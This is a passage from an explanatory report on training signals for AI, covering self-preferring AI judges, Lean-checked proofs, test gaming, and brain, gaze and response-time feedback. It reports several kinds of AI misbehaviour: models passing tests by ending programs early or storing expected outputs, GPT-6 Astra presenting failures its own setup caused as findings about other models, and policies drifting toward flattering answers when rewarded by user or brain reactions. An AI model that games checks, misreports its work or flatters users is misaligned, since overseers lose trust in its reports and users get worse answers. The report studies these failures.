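| Constitutional AI (2022) | About ten principles | Harmful requests from crowd workers; a few sample critiques | Human comparisons on helpfulness | Comparisons by crowd workers |
| Deliberative alignment | Safety policies | Requests, but no written answers | Human text and earlier feedback | Mostly automatic safety tests that people designed |
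| Rubric from a constitution | Anthropic's constitution; the researchers' revisions of the rubric | Requests, partly from public datasets | Human text and whatever feedback shaped the three open models | An OpenAI model as grader for politics and harm |

The judge's own training is the easiest of these to overlook, because a developer who uses no human labels may still rely on a judge trained on them.

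### Judges that prefer their own work

AI judges also prefer their own output, a bias that human annotators don't share. An early study, *llm evaluators recognize and favor their own generations*, had models score summaries from 1 to 5. If GPT-4 gave its own summary of an article a 3 and Claude 2's summary a 2, Claude's share of the points was 2/(2 + 3), or 0.4. GPT-4 was much better at recognising its own summaries than two weaker models were at recognising theirs.

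A low share for Claude could mean that GPT-4's summary was better, so a fair test needs cases where the judge's own answer is worse. Even then, the judge may pick its own answer by mistake rather than out of bias. Suppose a judge picks its own wrong answer over a correct one 40% of the time. If it picks another model's wrong answer to the same question 35% of the time, only 5 percentage points are self-preference, and the other 35 come from difficulty telling correct answers from wrong ones.

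More capable models still seem to favour their own work. *Self Preference Undermines LM Evaluation* (2025) found that stronger models are better judges overall but overestimate their own accuracy, and that their judgement suffers more when their own answer is wrong. Some ways of disguising who wrote an answer can help, but others don't. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) covers a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, in which more advanced models were no less biased towards their own work and sometimes more so.

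The bias persists in current models. The research group Epoch AI tests models on tasks from its own work, such as planning research projects and designing graphics. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six models met Epoch's standard for its employees, and that models preferred their own output to better human work. Feedback from a model that can't identify why the human work is better can't train another model to match it.

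*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an earlier round of the same tests, a pilot experiment in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. The model reported these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing, when its own setup had caused them. If an AI judge also misses the real cause, it will reward the report.

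Self-preference matters most when the judge and the policy are the same model or closely related, as in Gaebler and colleagues' experiments. Training then tends to reinforce habits the model already has. A judge from another developer should reduce the problem, but the two models may share habits if they were trained on similar text.

### Machine-checked mathematics

A verifiable reward comes from an automatic test instead of a judge's preferences. In the simplest case, the reward is 1 if an answer passes the test and 0 if it fails. Suppose a model attempts a problem eight times and two attempts pass. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so GRPO gives each successful attempt a score of (1 − 0.25)/0.43, or about 1.7, and each failure about −0.6. Training makes the two successes more likely. If all eight attempts fail, every score is zero and the model learns nothing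 from the problem, so developers need problems that the model can sometimes solve.

In mathematics, a program can compare a final answer with a known one, and a proof assistant can check the argument itself. In Lean, the most widely used proof assistant, a mathematician writes both the theorem and the proof as computer code. De Moura, Lean's creator, explains in *Lean* (2026) that the system relies on a small trusted core, the kernel, and that other programs can check the same proof independently. Such checking addresses what the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) calls a trust bottleneck, since no mathematician can personally verify every result they use.

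AI systems already use Lean routinely. According to Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026), researchers give the company Axiom's system a problem in ordinary language. The system translates it into Lean and develops a proof, and a separate checker verifies every step. Mathematicians then write an explanation for other people. In October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics papers written by a model, about 45% with Lean code. OpenAI has since withdrawn three papers because of a sign error, and none of the three had Lean code.

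A checked proof guarantees only the statement written in the code, which may differ from the one in the paper. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post from mathematicians who use Lean, illustrates this with Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem is that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers if n is 3 or more. A short version in Lean looks right but is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

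Nobody can prove that false version, so the mistake would be noticed. A mistake that makes a statement too easy is more dangerous in training. Suppose someone translating a theorem about prime numbers accidentally adds the condition that the prime is divisible by 4. No such prime exists, so the theorem is true whatever its conclusion. A model could prove it in a line or two and receive the full reward.

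Of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, about 38 have code that doesn't state the paper's main theorem, according to the Xena blog. OpenAI never claimed that it did. In one paper, the model gave a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra from 1960, but the code covers only a corollary, so Lean has not checked the proof of the conjecture. A Lean expert can usually spot such a mismatch quickly. Checking for one is much harder with the classification of finite simple groups, which Axiom's system has proved in Lean. The definitions needed just to state that theorem take up about 5,600 lines, and the blog's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the most intricate definitions carefully.

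Lean itself had a bug in 2026 that affected its soundness, the guarantee that it accepts only valid proofs. Such bugs are a smaller worry than wrong statements, because independent checkers can catch them. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) is optimistic about AI's role but warns that hasty, careless translation of mathematics into code could do lasting damage. People still have to decide whether the code means what they intended, even in mathematics, where automatic tests work best.

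### What a test leaves out

Most tests are much less complete than a proof checker. Suppose a developer tests a sorting program on three lists. A model can try to write a program that sorts any list, or it can write one that stores the three expected results. If attempts at a general program pass 30% of the time and stored results always pass, storing the results gets 0.7 more reward on average. Suppose also that the model can't predict which general attempts will pass, and that before training it is a thousand times more likely to attempt a general program. With a KL penalty weight of β = 0.05, the best policy still stores the results about exp(0.7/0.05)/1,000, or 1,200, times as often as it attempts a general program.

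Models sometimes learn to pass automatic tests without solving the task. OpenAI reported in 2025, for example, that a model in training on programming tasks had learned to end the program before all the tests had run. Developers can make such cheating harder by adding tests and hiding some of them from the model. But they have to anticipate each shortcut or notice it afterwards, and noticing it usually requires somebody to read what the model wrote.

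Better tests of correctness still wouldn't cover everything people want. A program for getting into a Wi-Fi network passes its test if it connects, whether or not the owner agreed. A test can check for permission only if someone has recorded it, for instance in a list of approved networks. Kindness depends on the listener, since the same blunt remark may help one person and hurt another. Honesty is partly testable. The benchmark MASK compares a model's statements under pressure with those it makes otherwise, which can expose a lie but not a misleading choice of true facts.

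Optimists can point out that developers have already turned several alignment problems into tests. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 develop training methods against ten failures, including deception and sycophancy. Public benchmarks measured which methods worked. The best methods reduced the failures significantly, and also worked on a benchmark that the agents had not trained against and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight experienced researchers, with up to eight hours each, did less well than the agents.

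This is strong evidence that AI can do much of the work once a good test exists, but weaker evidence that people can be less involved, because people had already identified the ten failures and built ways to measure them. Chen and colleagues contrast these problems with harder ones that have no such benchmark, such as supervising work that people can't check. Epoch's results also suggest caution about relying on benchmarks alone. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were roughly tied on its index of automatic benchmarks, but 17 points apart when people graded their work by hand.

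## What brain recordings could add

A contractor who compares two bear stories might laugh at one, lose interest halfway through the other and hesitate before choosing. The reward model learns only which story the contractor chose. A recording of the contractor's brain activity might preserve some of the rest, so several researchers have proposed using such recordings as training data. Their proposals only need devices that read from the brain, whereas the better-known idea of merging people with AI systems, which Elon Musk has promoted, also needs devices that write to it.

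### Three uses in alignment proposals

In 2021, the philosopher Robert Long described three ways to use brain recordings in alignment, drawing mostly on conversations with Evan Hubinger.

One is imitative amplification, in which a model learns to copy the answers of a person who has the model's help. For the holiday question, the transcript shows that the person asked about passports and then answered "Bali". A recording might also contain traces of the person considering Hawaii and rejecting it. If the model had to predict parts of the recording as well as the words, it might learn to reach answers in a more human way, rather than through a shortcut that produces the same words. In a variant, the model receives the recording as an extra input and predicts only the words. Hubinger considers this trickier to set up, and the finished model would have to work without that input whenever nobody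 was wearing a headset.

Recordings could also give debate and approval-based amplification a more detailed approval signal. A debate normally yields one verdict. The judge's brain activity might show a reaction to each statement, so training could reward a particular remark, such as the one about the express passport service, rather than everything the winner said. Long leaves open whether this would work better than asking judges for a rating from 1 to 10. One early reader of the proposal thought it would help to measure many reactions at once, such as amusement, disgust and excitement, because hardly anyone could rate an answer on fifteen scales. The reader also noted that some of the brain areas involved are deep inside the head and hard to record.

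The remaining use Long discusses is value learning. Several combinations of goals and biases can explain why Maria always presses the coffee button, and recording her brain while she drinks might narrow them down. If her brain responded to coffee, but not to tea, as it does to other things she enjoys, it would seem less likely that she wants tea and always picks what she wants least. Long found it hard to say more without a detailed account of how the brain represents value.

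### Where ordinary labels fall short

Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024), in *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, a long survey of how neuroscience might make AI safer, name four cases in which brain data could be especially useful:

- People find it hard to give an explicit label, as with moral judgements, complex emotions and long-term decisions.
- People can do a task but can't explain or demonstrate how, as when a driver avoids an accident or someone senses tension in a conversation.
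- The process matters as well as the result, as in reasoning and planning.
- The mental state is itself the thing to measure, along with whether it matches the person's behaviour. Examples are intent, trust and sycophancy.

Some researchers describe training on brain data as a kind of process supervision, which rewards a model for its steps as well as its final answer. People usually have to write or check those steps, which is tedious, and they leave out whatever they did without noticing. Brain recordings might fill some of these gaps. For instance, a language model could learn to produce "brain tokens", which are predicted pieces of a person's brain activity, and use them to write its answer, much as reasoning models write notes before they answer. A Go program could learn to examine each line of play about as often as a human player's brain activity suggests the player considered it.

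When Mineault and colleagues wrote their survey, nobody had clearly shown that brain data could improve a model in a way directly relevant to safety. One team had fine-tuned language models on brain scans of people making moral decisions and found no effect, though Mineault and colleagues think the team may have had too little data. A more human-like model is also not always safer. In The Transmitter's *Does the solution to building safe artificial intelligence lie in the brain?*, one of the survey's authors cautions against assuming that everything about people is safe, and suggests copying only the useful parts.

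*A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (Donoso, 2026) makes the more ambitious proposal of training general-purpose models on brain data alongside text. Donoso, who works at the company Ouroboros Neurotechnologies, argues that because everything a person deliberately writes or says originates in their brain, their brain activity over time contains all the information in their observable actions and much more. While someone chooses their next word, for example, their brain activity may reflect how much they value that word, how confident they are and which alternatives they are considering.

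But no instrument records B(t). Developers can only get B*(t), a noisy approximation, and the proposal depends on whether B*(t) contains anything useful that is missing from A(t). The richness of the brain doesn't guarantee that it does, so only experiments can settle the question.

Donoso outlines two methods. Reinforcement learning from human brain adds one term to the usual RLHF objective:

average of r(x, y) + α · B(x, y) − β · log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x))

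The new term B is a single number computed from activity in brain areas involved in valuing things, and α sets its weight. Since the policy writes far more answers than anyone could read, a second model would have to predict B for most of them, just as the reward model predicts ratings. Donoso also suggests more modest versions, in which a brain signal of confidence could determine how much each rating counts, or the reward model could learn to predict brain signals as well as ratings, which might make it more robust.

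The other method, chain of thought from human brain, lowers the reward for a reasoning step if brain signals suggest that a person would find the step unreliable and start looking for alternatives. Hard problems can take people days, much longer than a recording session, so it is unclear how far the results would carry over to them. Donoso's follow-up, *Toward a Reasoning Curriculum for Brain-Trained Foundation Models* (2026), proposes a series of experiments that begins with simple, narrow tasks and moves on to open-ended ones.

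### What half an hour of recording is worth

Long quotes Hubinger asking how much meaningful data a person with such a device would produce in 30 minutes, compared with someone who is just typing. Mineault and colleagues make a rough answer possible by listing the best reported rates, in bits per second, at which people have sent information through different devices. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

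| Method | What it measures | Task | Bits per second | Bits in 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary speech | (no device) | Talking | 39 | 70,000 |
| EEG with a flickering screen | Voltages on the scalp | Choosing symbols by looking at them | 16.86 | 30,000 |
| Implanted electrodes | Electrical activity, from inside the skull | Decoding speech | 13.33 | 24,000 |
| fMRI | Blood flow and oxygen, with a large magnetic scanner | Decoding text | 6.95 | 12,500 |
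| EEG | Voltages on the scalp | Spelling | 1.31 | 2,400 |
| MEG | Magnetic fields outside the head | Spelling | 1.31 | 2,400 |
| fNIRS | Blood oxygen near the brain's surface, with near-infrared light | Choosing among three options | 0.078 | 140 |

One comparison between two answers carries at most 1 bit. If reading two stories and choosing between them takes a minute, half an hour of comparisons gives at most 30 bits. If a random 20% of the choices are wrong, each carries at most 0.28 bits about what the person would usually choose, and the maximum falls to about 8 bits. By this measure, even the fNIRS task provides more information than half an hour of ordinary labelling, and implanted electrodes provide hundreds of times more.

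However, these rates measure communication, not evaluation. In a spelling task, a person deliberately sends a message, and the researchers know what the message should be, so they can count the errors. An annotator who reads a bear story isn't sending anything. Much of their brain activity will reflect the words on the screen, which the developer already has. In the fast EEG method, each symbol flickers at its own rate, and the brain's visual response follows the symbol that the person is looking at. The recording therefore shows which symbol they are looking at, but not what they think of it.

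The developer wants to know which story is better, by how much and why. Choosing the better story provides at most 1 bit, however fast the device. Rating the strength of the preference on a seven-point scale adds at most 2.8 bits, and marking each of 20 sentences as good, bad or neutral adds at most 32. Annotators can do all of this with a mouse. They can also explain their reasons aloud, and speech is faster than any of the devices in the table.

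Mineault and colleagues see two situations in which brain data would still be worth collecting. The first is if it becomes cheaper per bit than behavioural data, which they call a high bar, since behavioural data is easy to collect online and often less noisy. The second is if it provides information that can't be obtained from behaviour at all.

That second possibility is also the best answer to *Brain-Computer Interfaces and AI Alignment*, a sceptical review by the pseudonymous author niplav (2021). Niplav argues that people can already do almost all the supervision a brain interface would allow, such as giving feedback or inspecting a network, with a keyboard, and that the interface would only make them faster. If it doubles the speed of supervision, the advantage disappears as soon as the AI system becomes twice as capable. The same devices might also speed up work on making AI more powerful.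 Niplav also worries that the money could instead go to better-developed approaches such as interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model.

The point about speed is convincing for anything that annotators could report if asked. It doesn't apply to reactions that people can't put into words, if such reactions exist and a device can read them. Collecting the arguments made niplav slightly more favourable to the idea. When pressed for a number, niplav raised the estimated value of such research by a factor of about 1.5, but admitted to not having thought much about the figure.

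### Giving a signal a meaning

Developers can use a voltage recorded on the scalp only after someone has linked it to a state such as approval, doubt or boredom, a step called grounding. Usually, people rate many answers while wearing the recording device, and a decoder (a model that turns a recording into a label or a score) learns to predict their ratings. The decoder therefore also learns the faults in those ratings. If annotators overrate long stories, it will learn to give high scores to the brain activity that goes with reading long stories.

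The problem is less serious for random errors. If people click the wrong button 20% of the time, a decoder with enough data can still learn the brain activity that goes with the usual choice. But an ordinary reward model can also average out random errors, without brain recordings.

A developer could also train the decoder on choices between snacks or sums of money, where people probably make fewer mistakes, and then use it to score bear stories. This would keep biases in rating stories out of the decoder's training data. The approach relies on evidence, cited by Donoso, that an area at the front of the brain, the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, tracks the value of very different goods, as if in a common currency. But it assumes that activity in this area means the same thing in both settings, although the same brain area can take part in many mental processes. Neuroscientists call inferring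 a mental process from activity in a brain area "reverse inference".

Suppose a brain area is active for 80% of the answers a person values and 40% of the answers they don't value, perhaps because some of those are surprising. If the person values half of all answers, activity in the area raises the probability that they value a given answer from 50% to 0.8/(0.8 + 0.4), or 67%. Asking the person would usually give better evidence.

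The same difficulty limits what recordings can do for value learning. Suppose a scan of Maria shows one pattern for coffee and another for tea. Nothing in the patterns marks one as liking and the other as disliking, so an observer who swapped the labels would still conclude that she wants tea. Comparing the patterns with her response to other pleasures helps only if the observer already knows what she finds pleasant. Recordings can rule out many accounts of what Maria wants, but only once someone assumes which brain activity counts as wanting something.

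Imitation could avoid the problem, because a model can learn to predict a signal without anyone knowing what it means. But nobody would know whether the model had learned a step in the person's reasoning or, say, electrical activity from a clenched jaw.

### Reactions and considered values

A decoder could measure a person's reaction perfectly and still mislead the developer about what the person wants. In Liang and colleagues' shopping experiment, buyers' satisfaction with one chatbot fell sharply once they learned whether the product met their requirement. A brain recording made during the conversation, before they learned this, would probably have shown that they were satisfied.

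Donoso cites studies in which activity in the brain's valuation areas changed with a person's current state and with how much self-control they were exerting. Someone on a diet may react strongly to a cake but choose fruit, and an assistant that relied on the reaction rather than the choice would bring the cake. Rodemann and colleagues object to treating observed behaviour as the goal, and their objection applies even more to brain activity, which the person has had no chance to correct.

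Donoso, in contrast, sees it as an advantage that some of these responses are automatic, because this makes them more immediate than ratings. An automatic response might, for example, show discomfort that a polite annotator wouldn't report. Although it would be reckless to always trust the recording over the rating, a developer could treat a conflict between them as a reason to ask the annotator again, perhaps a few days later.

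Brain recordings used to identify unstable labels would have to improve on simply asking people how much better their chosen option is. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people were less likely to repeat a choice they had called "slightly better" than one they had called "much better", so these ratings already identified many of the unstable labels.

### Training a model to provoke a response

Training pushes the policy to increase any signal in the reward, whether or not this helps the user. Suppose the starting model writes an accurate answer and a flattering one equally often. The reward model gives the accurate answer 1 and the flattering one 0.8, while the brain signal B is 0.2 for the accurate answer and 0.9 for the flattering one. With β = 0.05 and no brain signal, the best policy writes the accurate answer about 55 times as often as the flattering one. Adding B with weight α = 0.5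 raises the total rewards to 1.1 and 1.25, and the best policy then writes the flattering answer about 20 times as often as the accurate one. The best policy writes the flattering answer more often once α exceeds about 0.29.

Something similar may have happened with OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update, which was trained partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users can at least think before they rate a response, whereas a brain recording could capture their reaction before they have had time to think.

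The European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, which advises the European Commission, raises a related concern about systems already in use. Its September 2026 statement, *Governing neuro-AI*, warns that systems combining AI with brain sensors could infer hidden mental states and shape people's thinking through continuous feedback. The group adds that many of these abilities are still unevenly developed.

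Training on predicted brain responses is cheaper than training on measured ones but adds a further risk. According to Neuroscience News' *Meta's TRIBE AI*, Meta's model TRIBE can predict brain responses to sights, sounds and language, even for people it has no recordings of, at a fraction of the cost of scanning them. A developer could use such a model to score millions of answers, but the policy would then be trained to score well with the predictor, even where the predictor is wrong. Predicted brain responses offer no obvious protection against the over-optimisation that Gao and colleagues measured with reward models, and only new recordings from real people would reveal it.

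The simplest precaution is to leave brain signals out of the reward. Developers could instead use them to decide which labels to recheck, or to test whether people's reactions to a finished model differ from their ratings of it. A policy would then have much less opportunity to exploit the signals. Devices that only read brain activity also avoid the most alarming danger in niplav's review, that an AI system could take control of a person through a direct connection to the brain. The system could still learn more about how to influence people, however.

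### What the judge does not know

A brain recording can only reveal what is in the judge's head. If a persuasive but wrong answer has convinced the judge, the recording will probably show that the judge is convinced. In Lang and colleagues' installation example, a judge who reads a blank log can't tell whether the assistant hid a failure, and a scan of the judge couldn't reveal it either. The task was easier in experiments that used EEG error signals to train robots, because the people watching could see when the robot went wrong.

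Brain recordings might help if people notice more than they report. An experienced programmer may hesitate at a line of code without knowing why, and a signal of that doubt could prompt a slower check of the program. This fits the second of Mineault and colleagues' four cases, skills that people can't explain. But stated confidence already provides some of this information. In Carro and colleagues' debates, confident judgements were more often right, so to add anything, a brain measure would have to identify mistakes among the judgements that people feel sure about.

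A warning can also fail when no information is missing. OpenAI's expert testers had said they were uneasy about the GPT-4o update, and the company released it anyway.

### Cost and the amount of data

Brain data are noisy and differ from person to person, so Mineault and colleagues recommend recording a few people for a long time, at least tens of hours each and ideally hundreds. An fMRI scanner needs its own room, technicians and coolant, and the person being scanned has to lie still. Donoso replies that developers already pay for annotation sessions, so the only relevant cost is that of adding a device, which would be small for a simple EEG headset.

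That reply works for the headset but less well for the signals Donoso most wants to use. EEG mainly records the cortex, the brain's outer layer. The ventral striatum, which responds to reward, and the amygdala, which is involved in emotion, lie beneath it. fMRI can record the whole brain, but it is slow and expensive. Donoso hopes that models will learn to predict fMRI activity from EEG, but the signal would then depend on yet another model's predictions.

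The largest reported collection takes the opposite approach from the one Mineault and colleagues recommend. Tom's Hardware's *Basement AI lab captures 10,000 hours of brain scans* describes how Conduit, a San Francisco start-up, collected 10,000 hours of recordings from thousands of people over six months. Participants sat in booths for two-hour sessions and talked or typed to a language model while wearing headsets that combined EEG, fNIRS and other sensors. The total amounts to about 5,000 sessions, so most people can have come only a few times. Conduit began with rigid tasks but switched to free conversation after noticing that engaged participants produced better data.

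Conduit says that its model began to generalise across people and booths after roughly 4,000 to 5,000 hours, which made it less important to remove every source of electrical noise. The company also cut the cost of each additional usable hour by about 40% between May and October. These are encouraging signs that such data can be collected at scale, but Conduit had not yet published details of its decoder, and the 40% fall doesn't show how the cost compares with that of a mouse click.

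Academic and corporate laboratories have recorded fewer people for longer. Özdogan, Landau and colleagues (2025) released *LibriBrain*, a dataset of more than 50 hours of MEG recordings from one person. Meta trained its decoder Brain2Qwerty v2 on MEG recordings of nine volunteers, who were each recorded for ten hours and typed about 22,000 sentences in total. Decoding from outside the skull remains difficult. Jayalath, Landau and Parker Jones report in *Unlocking Non-Invasive Brain-to-Text* that their method for turning such recordings into text beat chance on standard measures, which earlier attempts had not done.

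All three projects decode language, so researchers can check the output against what the person said, typed or heard. Conduit aims to decode what people mean in the seconds before they speak or type, not whether they liked the language model's last reply. But its setting is close to an RLHF session. If participants also rated the replies, researchers could use the same booths to test whether brain signals and ratings together predict a person's later, more considered judgement better than ratings alone.

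Developers may not have long to find out whether brain recordings help with alignment. *Distillation of Neurotech and Alignment Workshop January 2023* summarises a two-hour workshop for 16 researchers, where participants ranked six ways to use neurotechnology for alignment, including brain signals as a reward. The approaches they expected to help most were also the ones they considered least feasible and slowest to develop. They worried that the hardware might arrive only after the AI systems it was meant to help align. These were quick group rankings, not forecasts, but hardware does usually develop more slowly than software.

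### Privacy and current rules

A brain recording, unlike a rating form, collects information that the annotator did not choose to share and may not know about. Donoso accepts that training on such data would need stronger consent procedures and strong protection for freedom of thought, since brain activity comes before voluntary actions and might predict them. The recordings also differ so much between people that removing names may not make them anonymous.

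Privacy rules for neural data are still developing. The United States has no comprehensive federal privacy law, and Antonopoulos explains in *Neural data as the newest frontier in data privacy* that the Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive uses of neural data only case by case. Some states have passed their own laws, and Law360's *What To Know As State 'Neural Data' Privacy Laws Emerge* covers those on consumer data from nervous-system activity. These consumer laws may not protect annotators, who are usually workers rather than consumers.

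*Would you trust your boss with data about your brain?* (Johnson, 2026) reported in August 2026 that companies, unions and lawmakers were competing to shape California's rules on brain data in the workplace. On 30 September, the governor signed Assembly Bill 1883, which restricts AI surveillance that infers workers' emotions or collects data from their nervous systems (Xinhua, *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks*, 2026). A company that wanted its annotators in California to wear EEG headsets would have to determine whether the law treats this as surveillance.

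International bodies have so far offered advice. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, published a paper on governing brain data in October 2026. According to LaCasse's *New OECD report examines neural data governance issues*, the paper recommends policies for using such data securely in research and business. The European Group on Ethics argues that protecting individuals' data isn't enough, and that governments should also look at the whole system of devices, models and companies that collects and reuses it.

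Consent is especially difficult because future discoveries in neuroscience may make it possible to extract new signals from old recordings. Donoso presents this possibility as a reason to collect them, but an annotator who agrees today to a measurement of approval can't know what someone might decode from the same file ten years later. A developer could reduce the risk by keeping only the decoded score and deleting the recording, but would then give up any later discoveries.

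## Feedback read from gaze and brain signals

A timer can record how long an annotator takes to decide, and a camera can record their expression and where they look. These methods cost much less than recording brain activity, and timing a choice costs almost nothing. Brain signals are therefore worth recording only if they add information that ratings and these cheaper kinds of implicit feedback don't provide.

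### How long a choice takes

People tend to choose quickly when they strongly prefer one option and slowly when they are torn. Psychologists describe this with the drift-diffusion model, in which evidence about two options builds up, with random ups and downs, until it reaches a threshold for one of them. A stronger preference makes the evidence drift faster towards the preferred option, so the person chooses sooner and more consistently. If the data don't include decision times, the model reduces to the Bradley-Terry model.

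Times are most useful when the choices are nearly always the same. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) gives the example of an online shop whose customers skip almost every product. The skips alone don't show whether a customer hates a product or just doesn't need it, but people tend to skip faster when they are surer. With the threshold set to 1, the model gives a simple formula:

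strength of preference = average choice / average decision time

Suppose a reader prefers story A to story B by 2 units, and to story C by 4. The model predicts that they choose A over B 98% of the time and A over C more than 99.9% of the time, a difference that could easily go unnoticed in a hundred comparisons. But the predicted average decision time falls from 0.48 to 0.25. In simulations based on three real datasets, an algorithm made fewer mistakes in finding a person's favourite option when it used decision times as well as choices. The times added little when preferences were weak.

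Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, adapt the formula for training reward models to include decision times. A developer has to estimate the average decision time for each pair, and a wrong estimate would distort the reward. Their method starts with rough versions of the reward model and the time estimates, and combines them so that small errors in either have little effect on the final reward model. In tests on synthetic and partly synthetic data, including preferences between images, the method did better than training on choices alone.

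Response times might also help when groups want opposite things. Suppose 60% of annotators prefer short answers with a strength of 1, and 40% prefer detailed answers with a strength of 3. In the drift-diffusion model, 53% of choices then favour short answers, although the average preference, 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, favours detailed ones. The people who want detail decide faster because their preference is stronger, taking 0.33 units of time on average, compared with 0.76 for the others. Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, give faster choices more weight and prove that the resulting estimate approaches the true average preference as data accumulate, even if each anonymous annotator makes only one choice. In their test on real choices between a smaller reward soon and a larger one later, estimates from choices alone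 stayed biased however much data they used.

This solution depends on everyone having the same threshold. Suppose a hurried annotator decides on half the usual evidence and prefers story A with a strength of 1. They pick the wrong story 27% of the time instead of 12%, but take less than a third of the usual time. The formula then gives a strength of 2, double the true value, because faster decisions raise the estimate. An estimate based on choices alone would be half the true value.

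None of these three papers tested people comparing chatbot answers. *ResponseRank* did, and response times didn't help. Its method ranks each annotator's comparisons by speed separately, so differences in speed between annotators don't matter. With simulated times, the method needed only 61–83% of the data to match an ordinary reward model. But the real annotators also had to rate several qualities and justify their choices, which probably hid any link between time and preference. A simpler form would remove that problem, though the times would still include reading two long answers, and reading time can vary far more than the time spent choosing.

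### Faces, eyes and pupils

Researchers have used people's facial reactions to train agents in simple tasks. Santaniello, Brower and colleagues (2026) describe two earlier systems in *An offline approach to fNIRS-guided reinforcement learning for robot behavior*. One, EMPATHIC, converted people's expressions and gestures into estimates of how well an agent was doing, and used those estimates to update the agent's policy in real time. The other decoded emotions and treated happiness as a positive reward and sadness as a negative one.

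Facial expressions are harder to interpret when the output is a text. A reader may look sad because a story is sad, and still think it is the better story. Santaniello, Russell and colleagues (2025) also point out in *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback* that some methods that read facial expressions ask people to adjust them deliberately. A deliberate smile is an explicit rating, which people could give more easily by clicking a button.

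Language researchers have used eye movements for longer. *Cognitive Feedback* (Harada and Oseki, 2025) lists studies in which eye-tracking data improved models' performance on tasks ranging from grammar to sarcasm detection. Lopez-Cardona and colleagues (2024) added gaze features to a reward model and reported that it predicted the choices in existing preference datasets more accurately.

The gaze data in that reward model, however, came from a second model that predicted from the text where a reader would look. Such predictions can help a reward model focus on important words, but they can't show how a particular annotator reacted. The gain is therefore evidence that adding a model of human reading helps a reward model, but not that recording annotators' eyes would improve their labels. Testing that would require real gaze recordings from the people who made the choices.

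Most participants in Wu's choice-blindness experiment didn't point out the swapped answers, but pupil measurements in choice-blindness research suggest that people register some of the swaps they never mention. If that also holds for chatbot answers, a change in pupil size could identify labels worth checking again. It could not correct them, because pupils also respond to brightness, effort and surprise, and their size doesn't show which answer the person prefers.

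### From a recording to a training signal

Experiments with brain signals mostly follow the same procedure:

1. People watch an agent, read a text or look at an image while a device records their brain activity.
2. Each stretch of the recording gets a label, such as "error" or "satisfied".
3. A decoder learns to predict the labels from the recordings.
4. The decoder's output on other recordings enters the learning process, for example as a reward or as a choice between two texts.

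The second step largely determines what the experiment can show. If the labels come from a program that has the correct robot actions, rather than from people's ratings, the decoder learns to predict the program's labels, and the person's opinion matters only to the extent that it agrees with them.

Four lines of work cover the main options. *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (Kim, Shin and Lee, 2025) trained a simulated robot arm with EEG responses to errors. Harada and Oseki used EEG to choose between film reviews for training a language model. *EEG-Based Brain-LLM Interface for Human Preference Aligned Generation* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) decoded whether people were satisfied with generated images. The Tufts group recorded blood oxygen with fNIRS, first to build a dataset and decoders, and then to train a robot.

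| Work | People and signal | Source of the labels | Baseline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | 12, EEG | Whether a robot had made an error in that trial | Reward for success and penalty for collisions; hand-designed detailed reward | 39% success late in training, against 0% and 54% |
| Harada and Oseki | 12, EEG | Sentiment labels from a public dataset | Text alone | 82.9% of pairs correct, against 79.3% |
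| Zhang and colleagues | 10, EEG | Participants' own ratings | Guessing (50%) | 80.7% correct |
| Santaniello and colleagues (2025) | 25, fNIRS | Near-optimal policies and planned failures | Guessing (score of 0.50) | Average score of 0.67 for two classes |
| Santaniello and colleagues (2026) | 21, fNIRS | Near-optimal policies | The same training without the brain signal | Better learning through value estimates, none through reward |

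### Error signals and a robot arm

An error-related potential is a brief EEG response that appears when someone notices an error. It is attractive as feedback because it is involuntary and comes soon after the error, so it can show which movement went wrong. Kim and colleagues trained a decoder on an existing dataset in which people had watched a real robot that sometimes behaved unexpectedly. For each two-second stretch of EEG, the decoder estimates the probability p that the person saw an error. The robot's total reward is 1 − p plus any rewards and penalties from the environment.

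The task was to pick up a can and set it down at a goal without hitting a lemon, a bottle, a cereal box or a loaf of bread. When the arm was rewarded only for success and penalized for collisions, it almost never succeeded, because it rarely reached the goal and so rarely received a reward to learn from. The EEG reward gave the arm feedback along the way.

The decoder was 70–90% accurate for most participants, but only slightly better than chance for a few. The arm could still learn, because random decoding errors average out. If the decoder output only "error" or "no error" and was right 80% of the time, good movements would receive an average reward of 0.8 and bad ones 0.2, a clear difference over thousands of steps. Giving the EEG reward more weight also helped, and the highest of the three weights tested worked best.

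But the EEG came from people who had watched a different robot, and the researchers replayed it during the arm's simulation. A replayed recording can guide the arm only if something matches error recordings to the arm's bad movements, and the paper doesn't explain how this was done. If a program did the matching, it could already identify the bad movements, and the EEG only added noise. The experiment would then be useful evidence that a robot can learn from a reward with the error rate of an EEG decoder, but it wouldn't show that people's reactions taught the arm something the designers couldn't have programmed.

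The paper's main motivation is that people like a robot to keep a comfortable distance from objects, even if its path is longer. But it measured paths against a predefined ideal, without asking anyone which paths they preferred. It also lacks a comparison with people who watch the same arm and press a button whenever it does something wrong. Pressing a button takes some effort, but it would probably give fewer false alarms.

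### Film reviews and a reader's EEG

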